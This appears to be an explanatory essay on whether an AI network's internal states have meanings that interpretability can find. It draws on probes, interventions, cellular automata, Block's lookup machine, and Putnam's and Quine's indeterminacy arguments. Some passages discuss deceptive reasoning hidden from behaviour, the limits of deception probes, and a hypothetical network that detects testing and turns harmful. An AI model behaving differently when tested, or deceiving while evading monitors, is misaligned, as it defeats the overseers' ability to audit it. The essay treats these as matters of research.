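# Whether an Advanced AI System's Internal States Have Meanings That Can Be Found

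## What would it mean for an AI system's internal state to have a meaning?

Most capable AI systems today, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are programs that turn numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple steps. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the method the trained network uses to solve a problem, and they usually do not know what that method is. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network does from its internal workings. Much of this research assumes that the numbers inside a network stand for things, so that a researcher who looked in the right place could learn, for example, that the network was processing the name of a city or planning to mislead its user.

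There are two opposing positions on that assumption. The meaning-agnostic position is that we cannot assume a capable system's internal states mean anything, because the system could work even if they meant nothing. The determinate-meaning position is that the states have a definite meaning which investigation can discover, and its defenders accuse the other side of giving up too early on a solvable problem. These names are descriptive labels, not the names of established schools of thought, and few authors hold either position in pure form.

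### Weights and activations

"Internal state" here means a network's activations, the numbers it holds at a given moment while it runs. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three whole numbers between 0 and 9 and outputs their sum. Each of its three neurons, here called A, B and C, multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The output is a weighted sum of the three neurons' values.

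| Neuron | Weights on the three inputs | Activation for 1, 2, 3 | Activation for 4, 5, 6 | Weight in the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

For the input 1, 2, 3 the output is 0×3 + 1×6 + 0×3 = 6, which is correct.

A language model is much larger, but it consists of the same two kinds of numbers. It splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), and in each of several dozen layers it computes an internal state for every token's position. *Represented but misread* (2026) points out that researchers can record, replace and restore every one of these states. Brain scientists have nothing like this access to a brain. The obstacle is interpretation, since anyone with the weights can print out all the numbers and still have no idea what, if anything, they are about.

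### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, labels each input for a property (such as whether a word is a noun), and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property.

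In the toy network, a probe needs no training. Neuron A always equals the sum of the first two inputs, and neuron C always equals the third input, so a probe on either one is right every time. But A and C have weight zero in the output, so nothing that happens in them affects the answer. The network therefore doesn't get its answer by adding the first two numbers, keeping the subtotal in A and the third number in C, and then combining them. Someone who saw only the probe results could easily conclude that it does, since a person might do the sum that way.

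An intervention would have caught the error. It changes an internal state on purpose, to test whether behaviour changes as it should if a proposed meaning is right. Geiger and colleagues copy a state from one run into another. For example, in the first run the network's input is 4, 5, 6 and A holds 9. In the second, the input is 1, 2, 3, but that 9 replaces A's value. If A supplied the subtotal, the output would become 9 + 3 = 12, but it stays at 6. When B's value from the first run replaces its value in the second, the output changes to 15.

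This is why an intervention is stronger evidence than a probe. A probe detects a correlation between a state and a property, but the network may never use that property. In a real network, nobody can find the idle neurons by looking for a column of zeros. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several ways a probe can mislead. The information may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. And a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise.

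Researchers have a standard check for an overly flexible probe. They give each word an arbitrary label, train the same probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity. Geiger and colleagues probed BERT, an early language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their probes for relations between single nouns, verbs and adjectives were close to 100% accurate at nearly every position in every layer, but selectivity was high only in the last few layers. Lower layers carry more information about word identity, so the probes there may have memorised the pairs. When the researchers swapped states, they found that BERT partly followed the logical structure they had hypothesised, while a simpler and much less accurate network did not.

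Interventions have weaknesses too. One common kind deletes the information that a probe can read and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. A drop in performance is evidence that the network uses the information, but the absence of a drop shows little, since the network may be relying on a second copy. A successful intervention also does not show that a piece of knowledge is stored in only one place. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that one part of a model stored a concept, but could still change the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part.

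### Information and content

Suppose the intervention succeeds, and a state both carries information about something and affects behaviour accordingly. Does the state then *mean* that thing?

The content, or meaning, of an internal state is what the state is about or stands for, and a state with content can be accurate or mistaken. Something can carry information without having content. The number of rings in a tree's trunk, for example, carries information about the tree's age. The count can be off, because a tree may skip a ring in one year or add an extra one in another, so *How Do You Measure the Age of a Tree?*, from the US standards agency NIST, advises comparing the rings with those of other trees nearby. If someone counts 80 rings and concludes that a 90-year-old tree is 80, the mistake is in that person's conclusion rather than in the rings. The person's belief that the tree is 80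 has content, because the belief itself is wrong, even if nobody ever examines it.

Information has an exact measure, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out as a starting point for a stricter notion:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. Smoke makes fire less surprising, so it carries information about fire. But the measure is symmetrical, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke. Such information is also very common. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the ink the printer had in stock. Yetman therefore adds that the system must be able to exploit the information, that doing so must enable it to behave reliably with respect to what the information is about, and that the state must help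 cause that behaviour. A traveller uses the map to find her way through the streets and not for anything involving ink, so for her it represents the streets. Yetman offers these conditions as sufficient but does not insist that they are necessary.

Other researchers require less for an internal state to have a meaning. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, April 2026) surveys how philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science use the word "representation". It finds no common definition and sorts the uses into three levels.

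In the most permissive sense, a representation is any state that carries information. Much of machine learning uses the word this way. Heart rate then represents excitement, green leaves represent past sunlight, and all three neurons of the toy network represent something. Under this definition, a state cannot represent something wrongly. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach left for a cup on the right, yet the states of their visual system carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's. The definition also does not determine a single thing that a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture, all at once.

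A stricter level requires the information to be useful for the system's goals, or to be in a format that other parts of the system could use. Neuron A still meets this requirement, since a subtotal is useful to an adding network. At this level a state can also misrepresent something, but only if the scientist assumes what the state's job is. For example, people sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose a brain area responds identically to faces and to face-like outlets. One could say that it correctly represents "face or outlet". To say that it mistakes the outlet for a face, the scientist has to assume that its job is to find faces.

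The most demanding level counts only states that the system uses, which excludes A and C and leaves only B. Even this standard does not always settle what a state represents. Biologists have known for decades that certain cells in a frog's brain respond to small dark moving spots and trigger its strike at prey. They still debate whether those cells represent "food" or "small moving objects".

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research, but the choice matters a great deal for the dispute here. On the permissive definition, every working network is full of representations, and the meaning-agnostic position is trivially false. It becomes a serious position only when "meaning" requires that the state could be mistaken. That requires a standard for what counts as a mistake, and it is not obvious what the standard would be for a language model.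 *Are language models rational?* (2024) presents the argument that the only standard of correctness for such a model's internal states is how well they help it predict the next token. If so, the standard is not truth, and arguably none of the states is a belief. The paper distinguishes this from the claim that the states represent nothing, since a state could represent the world without being a belief about it.

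### Existence, determinacy and access

The determinate-meaning position is really a bundle of three claims.

*Existence* is the claim that the system's internal states have content. Coelho Mollo (2023) argues in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a version of this claim is true of certain language models, particularly those tuned with human feedback, because they have the right causal and historical relations to the world.

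*Determinacy* is the claim that one reading of the states is correct and its rivals are wrong. Experiments do not always show which reading is correct. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that if deleting information about one property changes a model's behaviour exactly as much as deleting information about another, there is no way to say which property was responsible. Barez and colleagues list among the field's open questions whether researchers should expect a unique description of a mechanism or accept several.

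*Access* is the claim that humans can find and express the meaning. One reason to doubt it is that a probe can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that interpreters may project human concepts onto models that use unfamiliar ones.

Determinacy and access both require existence, since a state must have a meaning before that meaning can be definite or discoverable, but existence requires neither. The determinate-meaning position asserts all three. The meaning-agnostic position does not assert existence, so it cannot assert the other two. Intermediate positions are also possible. One can accept that the states have content but deny that any single reading of it is right, or think that the content is definite but that no human will ever be able to state it. Yetman accepts existence but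 leaves much of determinacy open, arguing that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models without taking a side on whether they represent the wider world or merely features of text.

People confuse three attitudes under the word "agnostic." The meaning-agnostic position is that the states may have no meaning, so nobody is entitled to assume they do. A stronger view, which needs its own argument, is that they have none. Yetman attributes something close to this to critics who treat language models as little more than look-up tables with an element of chance, which return stored patterns and represent nothing. The third attitude is that we need not know. Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would still need to understand a system's workings if its safety could be guaranteed by other means, and Sharkey and colleagues describe monitors that would flag a model's action as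 having abnormal causes even without a satisfactory description of those causes. Someone can favour such a monitor and still be sure that the states have meanings.

Different evidence bears on each of these three views. A convincing demonstration that one language model has a state with content would refute the view that no language model has such states. An agnostic would have to concede the point for that model, but could fairly reply that the next system may be organised differently. The demonstration would not affect the view that we don't need to know.

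### What depends on the answer

The question matters in practice mainly because it affects whether auditors could check a system for deception by reading its internal states. Barez and colleagues note that deceptive reasoning might show up in a system's internals even when it leaves no trace in its behaviour. If existence fails, the states have no meaning to read. If determinacy fails, two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same activations, and both verdicts could fit the data. If access fails, the system may have a definite plan that no auditor can put into words.

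Detecting deception from a system's internal states also takes more than identifying their topic. The philosopher David Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". The system's attitude matters too, since believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls for methods that recover both the proposition and the attitude.

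Current probes are some way from that. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that tells truthful from deceptive answers to factual questions. It split the model's activations into many features and ranked them by how heavily the probe relied on each, and separately by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the features that mattered to the probe seemed to have little effect on the answer. This is the same problem as with neuron A, in a setting where the mistake could be harmful. Sharkey and colleagues think even a crude detector could be useful, though. A detector that cannot tell a model that recognises deception from one that is deceiving will raise false alarms, but it can still catch the deceiving model.

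## Could a capable system have no meaningful internal states, like a crystal or a cellular automaton?

The meaning-agnostic case requires a plausible example of a system that does something difficult in an orderly way but whose internal states have no meaning.

### Crystals and messages

A crystal is ordered but has no content. In table salt, sodium and chlorine alternate in a cubic pattern. The position of every atom in a perfect crystal follows from the arrangement inside one small block (the unit cell) and the grid of points where copies of that block sit (the lattice). A grain of salt a tenth of a millimetre across contains tens of quadrillions of atoms, and this short description covers them all.

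In a crystal, each atom's position carries information about the others, so on the most permissive definition of "representation" the atoms represent one another. But no atom's position can be mistaken, because an atom in the wrong place is a defect in the crystal rather than a false statement about where the atoms are. Crystals can still be useful. A typical watch keeps time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal, which vibrates 32,768 times a second, and no single vibration can be wrong about the time even when the watch's display is.

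As a thought experiment, suppose a network's activations were like the atoms in a quartz crystal, arranged so that they produce the right result but don't represent anything. The obvious weakness of this comparison is that a trained network lacks a crystal's repeating structure.

In *What Is Life?* (1944), written before anyone knew the structure of DNA, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed that hereditary material is an "aperiodic crystal", a solid with a fixed arrangement that does not repeat. A repeating pattern can't hold a long message, because the repeats add no new information. DNA turned out to fit the proposal well. Its four bases can follow one another in any order, and cells build proteins according to that order.

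An irregular structure does not necessarily carry a message, though. The atoms in window glass also have a fixed arrangement that does not repeat, but nothing uses it the way a cell's machinery uses the sequence in DNA. By that standard, a trained network looks more like DNA, because its later layers use the activations of earlier ones. The agnostic therefore needs a better example, in which each state determines the next but none is about anything.

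### Rule 30 and Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by one simple local rule. In the simplest kind, the grid is a single row, each cell is black or white, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule gives an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. In 1981 the physicist Stephen Wolfram ran these rules on a computer, expecting such simple rules to produce simple behaviour. He recalls in *Can AI Solve Science?* that some of them, including Rule 30, surprised him by producing complex behaviour.

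Under Rule 30, a cell turns black if exactly one of these statements is true: its left neighbour is black; the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) is black. Starting from one black cell, the first steps are:

| Step | Cells |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | □□□□□■□□□□□ |
| 1 | □□□□■■■□□□□ |
| 2 | □□□■■□□■□□□ |
| 3 | □□■■□■■■■□□ |
| 4 | □■■□□■□□□■□ |
| 5 | ■■□■■■■□■■■ |

The middle cell at step 2, for example, is white because both statements were true of it at step 1. The rows look irregular almost immediately, although the three cells above each cell determine its color. If someone asks what the middle cell at step 5 represents, we can only cite the rule and the earlier cells.

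No one would call Rule 30 capable on its own, but a related rule, Rule 110, can produce capable behaviour. Under Rule 110, a cell turns white if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it and its right neighbour are both white. Otherwise it turns black. In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal, which means that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row, enough cells and enough time. In principle it could run a language model, and each cell would still follow the same rule as in a run that computes nothing of interest.

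This is a good argument that a capable system's smallest parts need not have content, but it does not show that the system as a whole has none. In Cook's construction, symbols travel along the row as patterns many cells wide, much like the gliders in the Game of Life, a better-known automaton. Someone who knew the code could find the symbols in these patterns but would learn very little from a single cell. Similarly, one memory cell in an ordinary computer may hold part of a photograph now and part of a bank balance later.

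The agnostic can reply that whoever sets up a computation in Rule 110 chooses a code and builds the starting row to match it, so there is a fact about what the patterns were supposed to stand for. Nobody chose a code for a trained network's activations, and an interpreter who is free to invent one afterwards can find a computation almost anywhere. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such an interpreter could find one even in a rock.

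### Processes without a shortcut

Wolfram also argues from automata like these that many processes are computationally irreducible. A formula can give the position of an ideal pendulum an hour from now without tracing each swing. No such formula exists for an irreducible process, so the only way to learn the outcome is to run the process step by step or do an equal amount of computation some other way.

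Wolfram bases this on a general hypothesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. A system produces its behaviour by a kind of computation, and predicting that behaviour also takes computation. According to the principle, the predictor's computations are no more sophisticated than the system's. If so, no person or AI can systematically predict the outcome with less computation than the system uses to reach it.

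Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, meaning aspects of it that one can work out with limited effort. Rule 30 has one along its left edge:

- The leftmost black cell always has white, white and black above it, which gives black.
- The second cell has white and black above it, followed by a third colour that makes no difference, so it is black too.
- From step 2 onwards, the third cell always has two blacks above it, followed again by a colour that makes no difference, so it is white.
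- The fourth cell then has black and white above it, followed by the previous row's fourth cell, and it takes the opposite colour to that cell. It is white at even steps and black at odd ones.

We can therefore tell that step 1,000,000 begins black, black, white, white without running the automaton a million times. The middle column has no pattern as easy to spot.

The same essay describes an experiment in which Wolfram trained a neural network to predict an automaton's behaviour, with partial success. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and he trained it on 32 million examples. From the first half of a run, it had to predict the rest. Its predictions were usually right where the behaviour was simple. Elsewhere they were often roughly right but wrong in the details, and small errors made the predictions after them less accurate.

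However, even a proof that a network was irreducible would not show that its states lacked meaning. Irreducibility limits how well we can predict a system without running it, while the meaning-agnostic position is about whether the system's states represent anything. Every variable in a hand-written chess program may have a documented meaning, such as the square the white king is on, and there may still be no way to learn the program's next move except by running it. Predictability doesn't imply meaning either, since a perfect crystal is highly predictable and its atoms represent nothing.

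### Training that keeps whatever works

Wolfram's experiments on training challenge interpretation more directly. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram (2024) replaces neural networks with systems simple enough to draw in full. Many of these are "rule arrays", which work like cellular automata except that each cell can follow either of two rules at each step. The choices of rule play the role of a neural network's weights.

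To train the array, the computer repeatedly changes one choice at random, runs the array, and keeps the change unless it made the result worse. In one task, the pattern that grows from a single black cell had to die out after exactly 50 steps. In another, the array had to compute a function with sudden jumps. The position of a black cell represented the input, and the position of a black cell also represented the output. After 50,000 random changes, the array came close to computing the function.

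Training succeeded in these tasks, but Wolfram could not find a recognisable mechanism in most of the results. Different random changes led to different solutions, and most of them just seemed to happen to work. This was true even of the 50-step task, which a person can easily solve by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen place. Random changes normally miss that solution and find a messy one.

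Wolfram compared such arrays with ones designed by hand. Rule 30 itself, for instance, is a small logical function. With p, q and r for the left, middle and right cells, 1 for black and 0 for white, it is

p XOR q XOR r XOR (q AND r)

where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. An engineer can lay this formula out as a rule array and follow each step. Arrays made this way tend to be considerably larger than those that training finds, and much easier to understand.

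Wolfram compares training to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around, rather than from bricks made to fit. The only explanation for the finished wall's pattern is that those stones were available. On this view, a trained network contains no design to recover. Wolfram also expects that forcing training to produce only understandable systems would cut it off from irreducible processes, and probably from much of its success.

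Of the evidence here, this comes closest to supporting the agnostic, but it has limits. Wolfram claims that trained systems have no general explanation that a person could follow, which bears mainly on whether humans can find a system's meanings rather than on whether it has any. His evidence is also largely visual. He saw no mechanism in pictures of the arrays, but one could still be there, just as encrypted English contains sentences that a person can't see by looking at it. Finally, a pattern that has to die after 50 steps has no outside world for its states to be about, whereas a language model learns from text that describes one.

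One of Wolfram's own results suggests that a messy system can still have states that serve a function. Wolfram trained rule arrays to take in a block of black cells, pass the data through a narrow gap in the middle of the array, and rebuild the block on the other side. These arrays also looked random, but they often succeeded, so the few cells in the gap must have carried information about the block's size, which later cells used to rebuild it. The states of the cells in the gap are a reasonable candidate for content by the stricter standards for representation, which require a system to use the information, and the array's messy appearance does not count against this.

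The training method also seems to affect how readable the solution is. For one survival task, Wolfram started from a uniform array and made the single most helpful change at each step instead of a random one. The result was slow but had an obvious mechanism. This shows that training does not always end in an unreadable solution, but it does not refute the trade-off, because the same method got stuck on the harder task of computing a function.

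### A machine that looks up its answers

A rule array works out its output, but the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that does not. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This idea comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

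In Block's story, a large team lists every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine would pass the Turing test, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows is its programmers'.

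Suppose the judge asks for the sum of 347 and 702. The machine prints 1,049 because somebody put that reply on the list. None of its states holds a running total or a carried digit, so an interpreter would find no arithmetic in the machine, however good the methods were.

The machine does have some content, because its list consists of English sentences, which mean something to the people who wrote them. Its place in the list also records what the judge has said so far. But it does no reasoning between the question and the answer.

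The main difficulty is size. Block starts from an old estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Conversations with the same opening could share storage, as branches of a tree, but the total storage needed would still grow exponentially with the length of the test.

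Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is arguing against a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But this reply is much less useful to an agnostic about AI, who is concerned with systems that people can build. No such system can store a reply to every conversation. It has to compute most of its replies from something more compact, so it must have intermediate states, and we can still ask what those states mean.

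McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that even the imaginary machine is mindless. If scientists had a working computer model of a mind, they could turn it into a giant table automatically, without anyone writing the replies, just as programmers speed up software by computing results in advance. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the original model with mental states should also credit the table with them. That seems too generous about individual states, because the conversion preserves the program's replies but removes the steps that led to them, which an interpreter would have wanted to read.

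Block describes another machine that avoids the exponential growth. It would compute the movements of every particle in a person's body, and so type whatever that person would have typed. In Block's view, when the machine imitated a philosopher it would only be computing the paths of particles, not doing philosophy. Its states would have a definite meaning, but an auditor couldn't learn from the position of one electron whether the simulated person was lying. The lie, if it was anywhere, would be in a pattern across an enormous number of particles, as the symbols in Rule 110 are patterns across many cells.

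### Predicting an agent without running it

Irreducibility may be a more practical problem once a system acts in the world. The argument is that training, like evolution, produces complicated mechanisms that nobody designed. Living things interact with their surroundings in ways that are very hard to predict, as ecologists find when a new species invades a habitat. An advanced AI system would plausibly be similar, because its behavior would depend on its environment as well as its own workings. If so, the most efficient way to find out how it would behave in a given environment would be to run it there, and even a detailed study of its activations would provide no shortcut.

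This is probably right about exact predictions, but an auditor rarely needs to know everything a system will do. AlphaZero is a chess program far stronger than any human. Nobody can say which moves it will play without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will beat a human opponent. People similarly predict one another from goals and habits, though they can't simulate a brain.

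Predictability is also a matter of degree. Almost every science relies on simplified models, and these work much better in chemistry than in ecology. For neural networks, they might work as well as in chemistry or only as well as in ecology. Neural networks are very complicated, but experiments on them are much easier to repeat than experiments on a forest.

Suppose researchers found that part of a network checked whether the network was being tested, and that the network's behaviour became harmful when they reversed the result of the check. The discovery would be important even if they could not predict a single sentence the system would write. Sceptics can fairly answer that this example is convenient. Some harms might arise only from a long series of interactions with the outside world, and nothing inside the network beforehand would correspond to them. Interpretation would then be more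 limited, but still useful.

Predictions about goals raise a further problem, because it isn't clear that a system with a goal must have a state that stands for the goal. Wolfram discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that advanced AI threatens human survival, in a podcast of more than four hours, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account, describes Wolfram as preoccupied at first with what "wanting" means and whether the word treats machines as people. Later they talked more abstractly, about systems that steer towards some outcomes rather than others. Wolfram then took seriously the possibility that accidents of training could give an AI a goal nobody intended.

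A system steers towards an outcome if it reaches that outcome from many different starting points and gets around obstacles on the way, whether or not any of its internal states represent the outcome. So a person can share Yudkowsky's fears about AI without believing that a network's internal states have meaning.

*Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, an essay prompted by the same conversation, defends a stronger use of mental terms. People constantly predict what others will do by asking what they would do in the same position, and they act on those predictions. The essay concludes that theories in mental terms can be objectively true or false, as physical theories can. But this method depends on the other mind being similar to one's own, and the essay says that a superintelligence's might not be. The argument supports talk of minds in general better than it supports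 any claim about a particular network's states.

### Structure in disordered materials

Physics offers some reason to think that a system without a tidy design may still be readable in parts, although the agnostic examples suggest otherwise. *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints* describes materials, such as semiconductors, in which impurity atoms are scattered through an otherwise regular solid. In certain materials of this kind, what happens near one atom hardly depends on the details of distant ones, so a physicist can replace everything far away with a smooth average and still describe the local behaviour accurately. A small disturbance also has only local effects.

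If neural networks had a similar property, a researcher could explain how a model completed a sentence from a few local mechanisms and a summary of everything else. Some of those mechanisms would be too simple to carry out a deception, so the researcher could look for it elsewhere. The essay presents this as speculation. Its author calls it "half fever dream", admits to knowing the physics only second-hand, and does not believe the specific model. Still, the physical examples show that a system can have reliable structure on a larger scale even when its details are disordered.

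Such structure may have more than one correct description. The essay gives the example of a simple model of a magnet. Physicists can describe its behaviour through the interactions between individual atoms, or through a series of averages over larger and larger regions. The two descriptions look very different but give the same results to very high precision.

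## If many readings fit the same system, is any of them the right one?

Two descriptions of a magnet can both be correct if they always give the same results. Readings of an AI system's internal states can conflict more seriously. One auditor might read a state as a plan to deceive the user, while another reads it as a guess about what the user wants. The determinate-meaning position can't accept both readings, but an old argument in philosophy suggests that readings are too easy to find for only one to be right.

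### A rock that runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a simple model of a computer, with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers sets out the argument in detail before attacking it.

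Putnam starts from the claim that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings always affect it a little. The construction then goes as follows:

1. Choose a period, such as 12:00 to 12:07, and cut it into seven one-minute stages.
2. Collect all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection s₁. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s₇. The collections don't overlap, because the rock never repeats itself.
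3. Choose an automaton and write down the states it goes through. Putnam's example alternates between A and B, so it goes ABABABA.
4. Let "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" stand for A, and let "s₂ or s₄ or s₆" stand for B.

The rock now goes through the automaton's states in the right order. Any other automaton would have done as well, such as one that counts to three and starts again:

| Minute starting | Rock's physical stage | Label for the alternating machine | Label for the counting machine |
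| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | 1 |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | 2 |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | 3 |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | 1 |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | 2 |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | 3 |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | 1 |

Putnam was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in running the right program. If a rock runs every program, then on this view the rock has a mind. The argument is about programs, but it also applies to meanings, because a reading of a neural network often includes the claim that the network follows some procedure and that a certain state holds one of the procedure's intermediate results. If every procedure fits the network, so does every claim about intermediate results.

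John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a much shorter argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run any program, including any that a brain runs. Searle thinks a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall but wouldn't address the deeper problem. A heart pumps blood however anyone describes it, but he thinks a physical state is a 0 or a 1 only relative to someone who treats it as one.

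### What a real implementation requires

Chalmers replies that Putnam copied only one run of the automaton. An automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances, including what would follow from states it never enters on a given run, while Putnam's labels cover only what the rock did between 12:00 and 12:07. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives a simpler example, in which a rock warms in the morning sun and someone labels its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. A rock that starts at the same temperature in the evening might cool instead, and the labels would no longer follow the rule.

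This defeats the argument as Putnam gave it, but Chalmers then shows how to repair it. Suppose the object contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whichever of many positions someone leaves it. With the dial in position 1, the interpreter labels the clock's states with the automaton's states from the actual run. If the automaton has a state that never came up in that run, the interpreter gives that label to the clock's first state with the dial in position 2, and continues from there. All the automaton's rules then hold, including those about what would have happened. The requirement about other circumstances is therefore too weak by itself, at least for automata that take no input.

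Adding inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. Chalmers compares two machines that output zero whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. If the first machine also has a dial and a record of its past inputs, it satisfies the definition for running the second machine's program, although no part of it tests for primes. Putnam had similarly argued that any system runs every automaton that shares its inputs and outputs. This is more worrying for interpretability than the rock, because researchers can already observe a network's inputs and outputs and want to know what happens in between.

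Chalmers's solution is to require each variable in a procedure to correspond to its own region of the physical system. Most interesting procedures have several variables, and the next value of each depends on the current values of the others, so the system must move to the right next state from every combination of values. An object can still meet this requirement by brute force if each part keeps a record of what all the parts were doing. But with three parts, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer than at the start, which is more than any rock or wall can hold.

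This is a convincing answer to the claim that everything runs every program, but Chalmers leaves some questions open. The brute-force object is physically unrealistic but logically possible, so the definition needs another clause, perhaps that a single uniform mechanism must underlie each rule. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can move a variable around. Chalmers accepts that most systems run more than one automaton. This doesn't trouble him, because whether a given description fits is still an objective question. It should trouble a defender of determinate meaning somewhat more, because several readings may remain after most have been ruled out.

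The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other restrictions with the same aim. Godfrey-Smith suggests that physical states with the same label should resemble one another, although Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings. Anderson and Piccinini propose that each physical state should carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as its label does. The warming rock fails this test because its exact temperature shows whether it has reached the first 1 or the second, while the label "1" does not.

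Some critics reject the appeal to other circumstances altogether. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the weaker claim that, for a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running a program. The objection has some force in debates about consciousness, where it is puzzling that a present experience should depend on events that never happen, but much less for an auditor, who mainly wants to know what a system would do in other circumstances.

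### Translation, charity and real patterns

Philosophers of language had already met this problem as a question about meaning. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might refer to attached rabbit parts, which are present wherever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which of the speaker's expressions means "the same as". A rival could translate that expression as "part of the same animal as", and the speaker's answers would then fit both translations.

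Quine concluded that incompatible translations of a language could all fit everything its speakers would ever be disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them right. This thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, is stronger than the claim that we lack the evidence to identify the right one. An agnostic about AI can use the argument, but it applies equally to people. If it shows that a network's states have no definite meaning, it also shows that human words have none, so it gives no reason to think that meaning is less definite in networks than in people.

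Donald Davidson, who built on Quine's work, pointed out that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of the speaker's words at the same time. In one of his examples, a ketch sails by and a companion admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its rear mast further back. Either the companion has misjudged the position of the mast or they use "yawl" for ketches. Under Davidson's principle of charity, interpreters should assume that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent, so if the companion had a good view, they probably use the word differently. Davidson thought interpreters could not find any meaning at all without charity. He accepted that it leaves some indeterminacy, which he compared to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

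Interpreters of networks need something like charity too. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a network that checks whether two objects are the same and gets one pair wrong. An interpreter could avoid calling this a mistake by widening the meaning of the network's internal state from "the same" to "the same, or that one odd pair", much as one could read a brain area that responds to both faces and outlets as meaning "face or outlet". The wider reading fits the network's behaviour better, so an interpreter who wants to say that the network made an error has to prefer the simpler reading despite its slightly worse fit.

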